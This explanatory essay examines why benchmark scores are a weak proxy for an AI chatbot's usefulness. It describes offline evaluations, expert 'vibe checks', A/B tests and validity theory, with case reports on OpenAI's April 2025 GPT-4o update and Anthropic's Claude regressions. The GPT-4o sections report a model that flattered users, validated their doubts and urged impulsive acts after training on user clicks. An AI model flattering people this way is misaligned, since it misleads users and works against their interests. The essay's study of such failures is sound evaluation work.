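# Why benchmark scores are a weak guide to an AI model's usefulness, and what informal expert testing adds

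## How a chatbot update is tested before release

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The companies that build these models keep producing revised versions, and each time they must decide whether the new version is good enough to replace the old one. They want to know how useful it is, meaning how far it helps people do what they need in the product and setting where they use it. Usefulness is hard to measure before anyone has used the model, so developers rely on a proxy, something easier to measure, which is usually a score on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and gives an example of their influence.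 In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and the result revived a field that had been short of money and interest for 25 years.

Developers also test a new model much less formally, by having experienced colleagues talk to it and report what it is like. Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, call this a "vibe check". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it along with the company's other pre-release tests. OpenAI published this account on 2 May 2025, a few days after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The account is one company's description of its own testing, and it names kinds of test without listing the individual tests, but it is detailed enough to show who judges what.

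### What an update changes

To update a chatbot, developers usually keep the base model, which comes out of the first and largest stage of training, and redo the later stages, called post-training. They first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a rating from a set of reward signals, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI says its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight of each signal matters a good deal because users may well like a wrong answer.

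OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Its engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. The pre-release tests apply to this combined model, which may behave differently from what the separate trials suggested.

### Offline evaluations

The first check on OpenAI's list is offline evaluation, which means running a model on a stored set of tasks and scoring its answers, without real users. The term comes from work on search engines and recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with user studies and with online evaluation on a live platform. The paper also notes that the method depends on the assumption that offline results predict how a system will perform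 in the real world.

Much of the appeal of offline testing is that it reduces the need for live experiments. On a recommendation service, a live experiment can take weeks and need millions of users to detect a small effect, and some of those users get a worse product in the meantime. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) therefore describes evaluation as a funnel, in which quick offline tests select the few candidates that will be tested on real users. OpenAI's procedure also narrows the candidates offline before testing them on users.

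The company's stored tasks cover maths, coding, chat, personality and "general usefulness". Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, interprets them as including public tests, such as GPQA's science questions, and similar private ones. The type of grader varies by subject.

Maths benchmarks normally score a model's answers against an answer key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems, with 1,000 of them set aside for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, or 6 each, and the scoring program checks whether the model's final answer is 6. A model can therefore get full marks with flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted, while a model that reasons correctly but slips in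 the last division gets none.

The best models have long answered nearly every GSM8K question correctly, so developers have moved to harder problems, but the scoring has changed less than the difficulty. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used problems from new mathematics competitions. Each model was told to put its final answer in a box. A program converted that answer into a symbolic expression and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the official one, so a correct fraction in an unusual form still counted. Each model tried every question four times, and its score was the average. A second language model also compared the answers, and the researchers checked by hand any case where it disagreed with the program. Answer matching doesn't work for competitions that ask for proofs in ordinary prose, so two human experts graded each of those solutions.

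For code, the scoring program runs what the model has written. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. One problem asks for a function called incr_list that adds one to every number in a list. Given [1, 2, 3], the function must return [2, 3, 4]. Such checks are called unit tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 per problem, and a program must pass all of a problem's tests to count as a solution. Earlier benchmarks had compared a program's text with a reference solution, which is a poor method because two correct programs can look completely different. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

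A coding score also depends on how many attempts the scorer allows. Chen and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Take ten programs of which three pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3, while pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The gap can be very large in practice: Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues were testing, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. A programmer who uses such a model for autocompletion gets one suggestion and has no unit tests with which to pick the best of a hundred, so the first number is much closer to that programmer's experience.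 Neither number reflects whether a colleague could read the code.

Chat is hard to score because a request for advice or an explanation has no answer key. The common solution is to have a judge compare two replies. Suppose someone asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, in words a six-year-old would follow. One model gives an accurate reply about wavelengths and scattering, and another gives a simpler, less complete one. The judge picks a winner, and a model's score comes from its wins over many such pairs. On the public website Arena, the judges are the visitors. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes before seeing the models' names. Arena uses the votes to make its leaderboards.

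Developers can also have another language model judge the replies, which is quicker. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supported this approach, reporting that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that its three model judges agreed with people less often, around 70% of the time, and with each other around 80% of the time. The two studies used different conversations, so this does not mean that model judges have got worse. But 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing between two replies at random would match a person's choice half the time. The higher agreement among the models also suggests that they share some preferences that people do not. For example, all three favoured whichever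 reply came second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time, although the order was random and people showed no such preference.

### Expert testing, safety checks and live trials

OpenAI's second check is the vibe check, which it more formally calls "spot checks and expert testing". In this informal testing, people converse with a model and judge its behaviour by experience and taste. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly and spend significant time with each new model. Because they improvise, they can follow up an odd reply, change the subject, or return to an earlier mistake, and they can notice faults for which nobody has built a test. OpenAI says the practice is meant to catch what automated evaluations and live trials might miss. However, a tester's impression is hard to turn into a rate or compare with last month's,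 and in its account OpenAI does not say how many testers it uses or how they record what they find.

People outside the companies test models in much the same way. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines "vibe-testing" as a practice in which the evaluator adapts both the input and the criteria for judging the output. A benchmark fixes both in advance, which makes its scores comparable across models but prevents the evaluator from changing the test to follow up on a suspicion.

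In the narrower safety evaluations, staff check the model's answers against a minimum standard, mostly on requests that a malicious user could use to do direct harm, but also on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, OpenAI assesses whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and has people inside and outside the company act as attackers (red teaming). In May 2025, a bad result on the core safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (the confident statement of made-up facts) more to track overall progress. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, pointed out at the time that signals about personality and general behaviour, which vibe checks provide, could not block a launch either.

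If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The company looks at total thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Of the four checks, only this one tests the real product with ordinary users, on whatever they bring to ChatGPT. But it records only what users clicked and how much they came back, and a thumbs-up for a wrong answer counts the same as one for a right answer. Interconnects AI estimates that the four checks together produce on the order of hundreds of signals per release.

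OpenAI has since added a check that tests the candidate model on real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that developers usually invent evaluation prompts, or pick them from real traffic because they are difficult or dangerous, so the results are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in normal use. In the new method, staff take recent conversations from users who allow it, strip out identifying details, and replace the old model's reply with a new one from the candidate. They then search the new replies for bad behaviour. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate OpenAI later saw in use. This is still offline evaluation, since no live user reads the replies. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.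 It also stops after a single reply, and OpenAI used it to measure misbehaviour, not helpfulness.

### What "useful" has to cover

OpenAI wrote that it treats its offline evaluations "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". How good a proxy they are depends on their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. This is hard to judge as long as "useful" can mean several different things.

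Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to review her plan for a café before she goes to the bank. The reply is correct if its sums and its facts about business loans are right. It also has to be clear enough for her to follow, and it has to suit the task. She needs two pages that a loan officer will read, so an essay on the restaurant trade would not do, however accurate. The reply must also be honest, which is separate from being correct, because it could contain only true sentences and still leave out that the café will lose money at the rent she plans to pay. Whether the conversation was good for her over time matters too, and that might depend on whether she kept her savings or learned to read a balance sheet herself.

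People who test models for themselves seem to focus mostly on the first few of these. When Itzhak and colleagues asked 51 volunteers how they judge a model's output, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. Nearly all were technical people who had answered a call on social media, so ChatGPT users in general may have other priorities. The researchers also listed eleven things that testers look at in a reply. The list includes trustworthiness but nothing about whether the user is better off a month later.

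The pre-release checks similarly measure some qualities better than others. An answer key or a unit test can check correctness when a question has a definite answer. A judge who compares two replies can assess clarity and, with enough knowledge of the person asking, suitability. Dishonesty by omission is harder to detect because the judge has to know what the reply left out, and an expert tester who looks for it probably has the best chance of finding it. Very little checks whether a reply serves the café owner's long-term interest. An A/B test comes closest, since it can track people's use of the product after the first reply, but a user may return every day because the model helps her or because it keeps telling her the plan is brilliant.

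## Case reports of updates that passed their tests and failed in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave people and their plans unearned praise. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The update had done well in the company's offline evaluations and in its A/B test. Anthropic had two comparable failures with its Claude models over the following year. Claude made more mistakes than before, and Anthropic's tests did not detect most of the damage. Both companies published long accounts of what went wrong, so readers can compare the test results with what users experienced.

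### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first statement on the episode. The April update combined several changes intended to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately.

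The change that attracted most attention afterwards was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the clicks seemed like good training data. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and a model trained on their clicks learns to give it. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

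An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless individually can have this effect together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6. Engineers add a second signal, with a fifth of the total weight, that scores the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The frank reply still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. Other engineers test a different signal with the same scores and weight, without the first addition, and also find nothing wrong. With both signals added, the primary signal has only three-fifths of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and user clicks are the only new reward signal it named, so the actual interaction was probably more complicated. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment.

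In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, suspected that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and used its predictions as the reward. He wrote that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest reward available, and that this one was probably too easy to optimize. He also thought memory made the update harder to test. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the flattery for some users, though it had no evidence of a general effect. To check for this before release, testers would have to invent users with realistic histories, and no set of invented users could cover everyone.

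The fullest account of how OpenAI chose this version is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the article, engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

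OpenAI also reported that its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and that the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests it ran before release tracked sycophancy. This was a strange omission, because the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy and OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

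The two accounts differ on how much the expert testers noticed. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. In their account, a team called Model Behavior did the vibe check, and a member of that team told them that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which they called sycophancy.

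Both accounts could be true. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so the channel may have been part of that discussion without ever producing a formal finding about HH. OpenAI's account also makes the launch easier to excuse, and the employees gave theirs months later, when they knew the outcome. The difference between the accounts matters because a manager can do more with a specific warning. If testers had said that the model flattered people, somebody could have spent an afternoon asking it about bad business ideas, but "slightly off" would have given a manager much less to check.

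OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' bad feeling about the update was enough reason to hold it back, despite its good scores and good results from users. The company launched it, citing the positive signals from trial users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints about the flattery started right away, and OpenAI later described more worrying behaviour, with the model validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff watched early usage for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, because this was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which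 took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that it did not want to lose. OpenAI thus chose the model that hundreds of millions of people would use for its measured capability, even while responding to a failure of personality.

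The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). Lambert agreed that OpenAI had relied too much on its data but sympathized more with the decision. He wrote that researchers and engineers are used to trusting what they can measure, and with so many measurements it is easy to assume that they cover everything. Odd models are also common. For example, many programmers still thought Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it because it made things up and behaved strangely. People trying to diagnose such a model can end up unsure whether anything is wrong. Lambert found it somewhat impressive that such failures were not more frequent.

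He also asked whether the new GPT-4o might have been a far better assistant for most purposes, and failed only when people wanted personal reflection or debate. Most of the criticism passed over this question, and OpenAI's evidence can't rule the possibility out. Its account shows that the model flattered people and that the company did not want it to, which is enough to justify the rollback. But the account gives no figures on whether people got less done with HH than with GG, and the measures OpenAI did have had already favoured HH.

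### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

A chatbot can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and customers reach it through Anthropic, Amazon's cloud or Google's cloud. Engineers have to keep all these versions equivalent. In late summer 2025, three bugs that overlapped in time made them differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs in unusual detail.

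The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). These requests got worse replies. At first the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

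The other two bugs appeared in the last week of August. One was a faulty setting that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The last bug was in the way Claude picks its next token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token and draws one at random from the likely candidates. Because a large model is spread over many chips, finding the likeliest tokens takes coordination between them, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to do this. Under certain conditions the method returned completely wrong results and could exclude the most probable token from the draw. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the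 underlying cause. The resulting errors came and went with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found these complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its first public notice, which Willison quoted at the time, covered 56.5 hours of trouble with a different model, Claude Opus 4.1. By then the routing bug had been active for about three weeks. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with the traffic change, which had seemed standard. They removed the faulty setting on 2 September. On 4 September they deployed a fix for the routing and began to withdraw the token-selection code,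 but they left that code running for the older model Opus 3 until 12 September, when they noticed user reports that fitted the same bug.

Anthropic had run its tests. It normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers try the system before a small group of users gets it. The company wrote that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". It said this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

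Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. As a rough example, suppose a model normally gets 80% right on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, eight questions are affected. If the model then fails half of those it would otherwise have answered correctly, its score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice when the standard error is about 1.3 points. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the same assumptions give a fall of more than six points. That is easy to see, but only in a test that runs during the bad hours and uses the same servers as customers. Anthropic ran evaluations regularly but not continuously on its live systems.

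Claude's ability to recover from mistakes also hides faults. A benchmark that scores only the final answer or the finished program gives full marks to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it. The user sees the mistake, waits for the correction and may wonder what else is wrong. The sticky routing made faults even harder to detect because it concentrated the bad replies on a minority of people. The average over all requests could look normal while one programmer got repeated bad replies and another, using the same model, had no trouble. Anthropic wrote that this mixture made the reports confusing and contradictory.

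Anthropic was slow to find the causes despite many complaints. Its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to user conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often could not read the exchanges that had gone wrong. Specific descriptions and examples from users helped them separate the three bugs. Willison (2025) welcomed the detailed account but thought Anthropic's reputation for running its models reliably had suffered notably.

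### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time only in Claude Code and two related products. Claude Code is an agent that reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, in many steps and with limited supervision. The model works inside a program called a harness, which supplies the instructions, keeps the record of the session and carries out the model's commands. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the harness. The API, the direct programming access through which most benchmarks run, was unaffected, so an outsider who repeated the usual benchmarks that spring would have found no decline.

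On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. Some users had complained that at high effort its newest model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. The tests were right about the direction of the effect, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind, which scores for intelligence and speed could not have measured.

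On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly cleared Claude's earlier reasoning. The session record normally keeps this reasoning so that Claude can refer back to why it made a particular edit. To save time and money, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working without its earlier reasoning, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have cached, which Anthropic believes used up people's usage allowances faster than they expected.

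This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and dogfooding, in which a company's staff use its own product in their daily work. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

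Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but Willison (2026) normally worked that way. He had 11 such sessions open as he wrote, after closing dozens more in the preceding days, and he estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Software testers usually start from a clean state to make results repeatable. Benchmarks do the same, so they can't trigger a fault that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

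The last change came with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Engineers added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. They tested it internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it on 16 April. Anthropic was already investigating the wider complaints, and as part of that work engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the model before it, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

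A benchmark did eventually show that the brevity instruction lowered performance, but it was not in the original set of evaluations, which had missed the problem during several weeks of testing. Anthropic does not name the benchmark or explain why the original set missed the drop. One plausible explanation is that Claude does some of its thinking in its remarks between actions, so a word limit does little harm on short tasks and more on long ones.

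Users had been complaining for weeks by then. The complaint that got the most attention came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a command. She found that Claude used to read several files before making a change, but now tended to start editing with less context, made more mistakes and needed more intervention. She concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

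Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of her data. He thought Claude was reasoning as much as before, but Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning. He acknowledged that the default effort had been lowered, and said users had been told through a notice in the program. The later account supports Laurenzo's main point, that the product had become worse, but not every detail. She dated the change in behaviour from late February into early March, so it began before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes. Something else may have contributed, or Cherny may have been partly right about the data. InfoQ also found that the symptoms she reported closely fitted Anthropic's three causes, although the company had not confirmed all her claims.

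Other complaints fit a particular cause. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code had been sloppy and repetitive for two weeks although he had set its effort to the maximum. A lower default effort setting can't explain that, and the brevity instruction had not yet reached users when Nolan quoted him on 14 April. The obvious candidate is the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. His report that he was using maximum effort was a good reason for Anthropic to look for a cause besides the lower default.

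Outside measurements of the damage varied widely. A second article by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cited the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure covered defects, security problems and task completion, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one change. The article also mentions tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Two older Claude models had scored 51% and 50%, so these tests give no sign of a sudden decline, but they compared models, and the faults behind the decline were not in the models.

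Willison concluded that the complaints had real problems behind them. Many users were angrier about the weeks in which Anthropic had seemed to blame them, and some told Nolan or wrote online that they felt "gaslit". Some also believed the company had weakened Claude on purpose because it was short of computing power. Anthropic denied this, as it had denied a similar accusation in 2025. Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but neither they nor outside analysts could see enough of the system to know why.

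### Why testers noticed one fault and missed the others

Expert testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release, but in both of Anthropic's cases users gave the first effective warning. This difference is due more to the faults themselves than to the people at the two companies.

Flattery was part of the new GPT-4o's manner, so anyone who talked to it for long was likely to encounter it. People also judge tone easily in conversation, and a benchmark with an answer key does not measure it. A vibe check was therefore close to ideal for catching the flattery, but it was poorly suited to catching the routing bug. If 0.8% of conversations went to the wrong server, a tester who opened ten new conversations had about an 8% chance of getting even one bad server, and would then have had to recognise the weaker replies as a fault and not as one of Claude's ordinary mistakes. Only a very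 large number of users could produce enough bad conversations for a pattern to show.

Anthropic's staff had a better chance of noticing the fault in 2026, since they used Claude Code every day. But they were using a different version from their customers, with internal experiments switched on. The company later said that more of its staff would use the exact public version. Because many of them never used the faulty version, the episode is weak evidence about how perceptive experts are, and much better evidence that informal testing has to be done on the version that will be released. Lambert had made a related criticism in 2025, that many people at leading labs use carefully written prompts or special model versions and so lose sight of what the average user gets.

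Users also noticed the GPT-4o fault within hours. OpenAI's A/B test had used real users too, but they clicked to approve replies and came back, while people who got the full release wrote angry posts. One reason may be that the two groups differed, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users. Another may be that users can explain a problem in a post. They have no button for marking a reply as fawning but accurate, and OpenAI later admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was.

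Complaints are also imperfect evidence, because there are always some. Anthropic wrote in both of its accounts that it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation. A company with millions of users will hear every week that its model has become stupid, and investigating each time would waste a great deal of effort. The most useful reports seem to have been those that described a specific change or included an example that engineers could reproduce. Anthropic credited such reports with allowing it to identify and fix the 2026 problems.

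### The launches that nobody writes about

The GPT-4o episode alone cannot show that companies should trust their testers over their metrics, because we would also need to know how often testers object to an update that then turns out well. Lambert quotes a remark by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but one published failure is too little evidence that they usually are.

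Published accounts of failed updates can make testers' doubts look more reliable than they are, because no company has a reason to publish a postmortem of a launch that went ahead over its testers' doubts and pleased everybody. Suppose a company releases 20 updates, its testers feel uneasy about ten, and one of those ten fails badly while the other nine work well. The company would truthfully report in its postmortem that some testers had felt something was wrong, but readers would not learn about the nine false alarms. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had found earlier versions slightly off, and Lambert's remark that odd models are common suggests that such feelings may not be rare.

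If a company holds back an update because its testers dislike it, nobody finds out whether users would have been better off with it. Some bad updates probably also go unnoticed. GG, the March version of GPT-4o, was too flattering by Altman's description, but it caused no comparable outcry until a worse version drew attention to the problem. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report what the expert testers thought of GG. If they approved it, the testers who were right to be uneasy in April had missed a milder form of the same fault a month earlier. Similarly, if Anthropic's engineers had not made their traffic change on 29 August, the routing bug might have continued to affect less than 1% of requests and been mistaken for ordinary bad luck.

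These accounts also come from the companies responsible, which wrote them after public complaints, knowing the outcome. They are credible about dates and technical causes, and some of what they admit is embarrassing. They are less reliable about how strongly people objected beforehand, because hindsight can make a doubt look more important than it seemed at the time, and a company may understate a doubt it would prefer to have been vague. A record of what each tester said before every launch, including those that caused no trouble, would avoid this problem, but neither company's account includes one.

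## When a test score can stand in for usefulness, in theory

OpenAI's offline evaluations gave good results for a model that the company withdrew within days. Psychologists and examiners have long dealt with this kind of problem. Nobody can observe intelligence or reading ability directly, so a tester infers it from answers to questions, and the inference can be wrong even when every answer is marked correctly. Measurement theory grew out of this work and applies to chatbots with little change.

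According to this theory, a test is valid only for a particular claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might reasonably conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This is easy to check, because accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, something one can measure directly. Someone else might conclude that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that one can measure only indirectly, and the same 15 answers are much weaker evidence for it. People need more evidence the further their conclusion goes beyond what the test measures.

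Usefulness is also a broad construct. A developer relies on a long chain of assumptions when inferring from maths, coding and chat scores that a new version will help people more.

### Checking whether a test measures the right thing

Testers assess construct validity using several kinds of evidence, including coverage, or content validity. People ask chatbots for advice, drafts and plans, so a benchmark of sums and short Python functions covers little of what makes a chatbot useful, however good the questions are. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 had such a gap because none of them tracked sycophancy.

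Testers also check whether a score agrees with an outcome they already trust, and they call this agreement criterion validity. A company could check whether the earlier versions of its model that scored higher went on to help people finish more of their work. If so, the score has predictive validity. This would be the most direct evidence that the score can stand in for usefulness, but the company would need a record of how much each version helped, and thumbs-up clicks are a poor substitute.

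Comparing tests also helps show what each one measures. Two tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), while tests of different qualities should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). If a helpfulness score goes up whenever replies get longer, the test may be measuring length. But two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same quality. In the data behind *One Capability or Many?* (2026), benchmark scores climb steeply with a model's release date, so two benchmarks may agree simply because newer models are better at both.

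Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether a result holds in other settings and what happens when people act on it. A laboratory that focuses on olympiad problems, for example, might neglect kinds of reasoning that olympiads don't require. Some psychologists count all these checks as parts of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat several of them as separate forms of validity.

### Resemblance to real use

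A test can measure a real ability and still be a poor guide to what happens outside the test. Ecological validity is how well results carry over to real use. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, traces the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object perceived through it. The meaning has since broadened, but Brunswik's version fits benchmarks fairly well, because a developer uses a score as a cue to a model's usefulness before that usefulness can be observed, and wants to know how closely the two are correlated.

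*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the ecological validity of benchmarks into content, task and context. Content is what goes into the model. The GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies contains every number the solver needs, whereas the café owner may forget to mention her rent. Benchmarks that take their prompts from real users, as Arena does, have more realistic content.

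The task is what the model has to do with the input. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, had its reviewers judge whether a person would "really use a model in this way". One HumanEval problem is to add one to every number in a list. Few programmers need help with that, but many need help changing a large program that other people wrote. A realistic task can still have unrealistic content. For example, a benchmark can set a real office job but describe it far more clearly than a manager would.

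Context is the setting of the exchange, including the system prompt, memory of earlier conversations, available tools and the program a person uses to reach the model. Wang and colleagues think researchers have paid less attention to context than to content and task. The harness faults in Claude Code in 2026 were failures of context, so more realistic questions would not have exposed them.

Schmuckler warns against using ecological validity as a "cudgel" against other people's research. An optician's chart doesn't resemble anything people read in daily life, yet it is a good indication of whether a driver can read a road sign. An artificial benchmark could likewise be a good proxy for usefulness, but its makers would have to show that it predicts usefulness, because its appearance gives no reason to assume so.

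### Why a larger benchmark may not help

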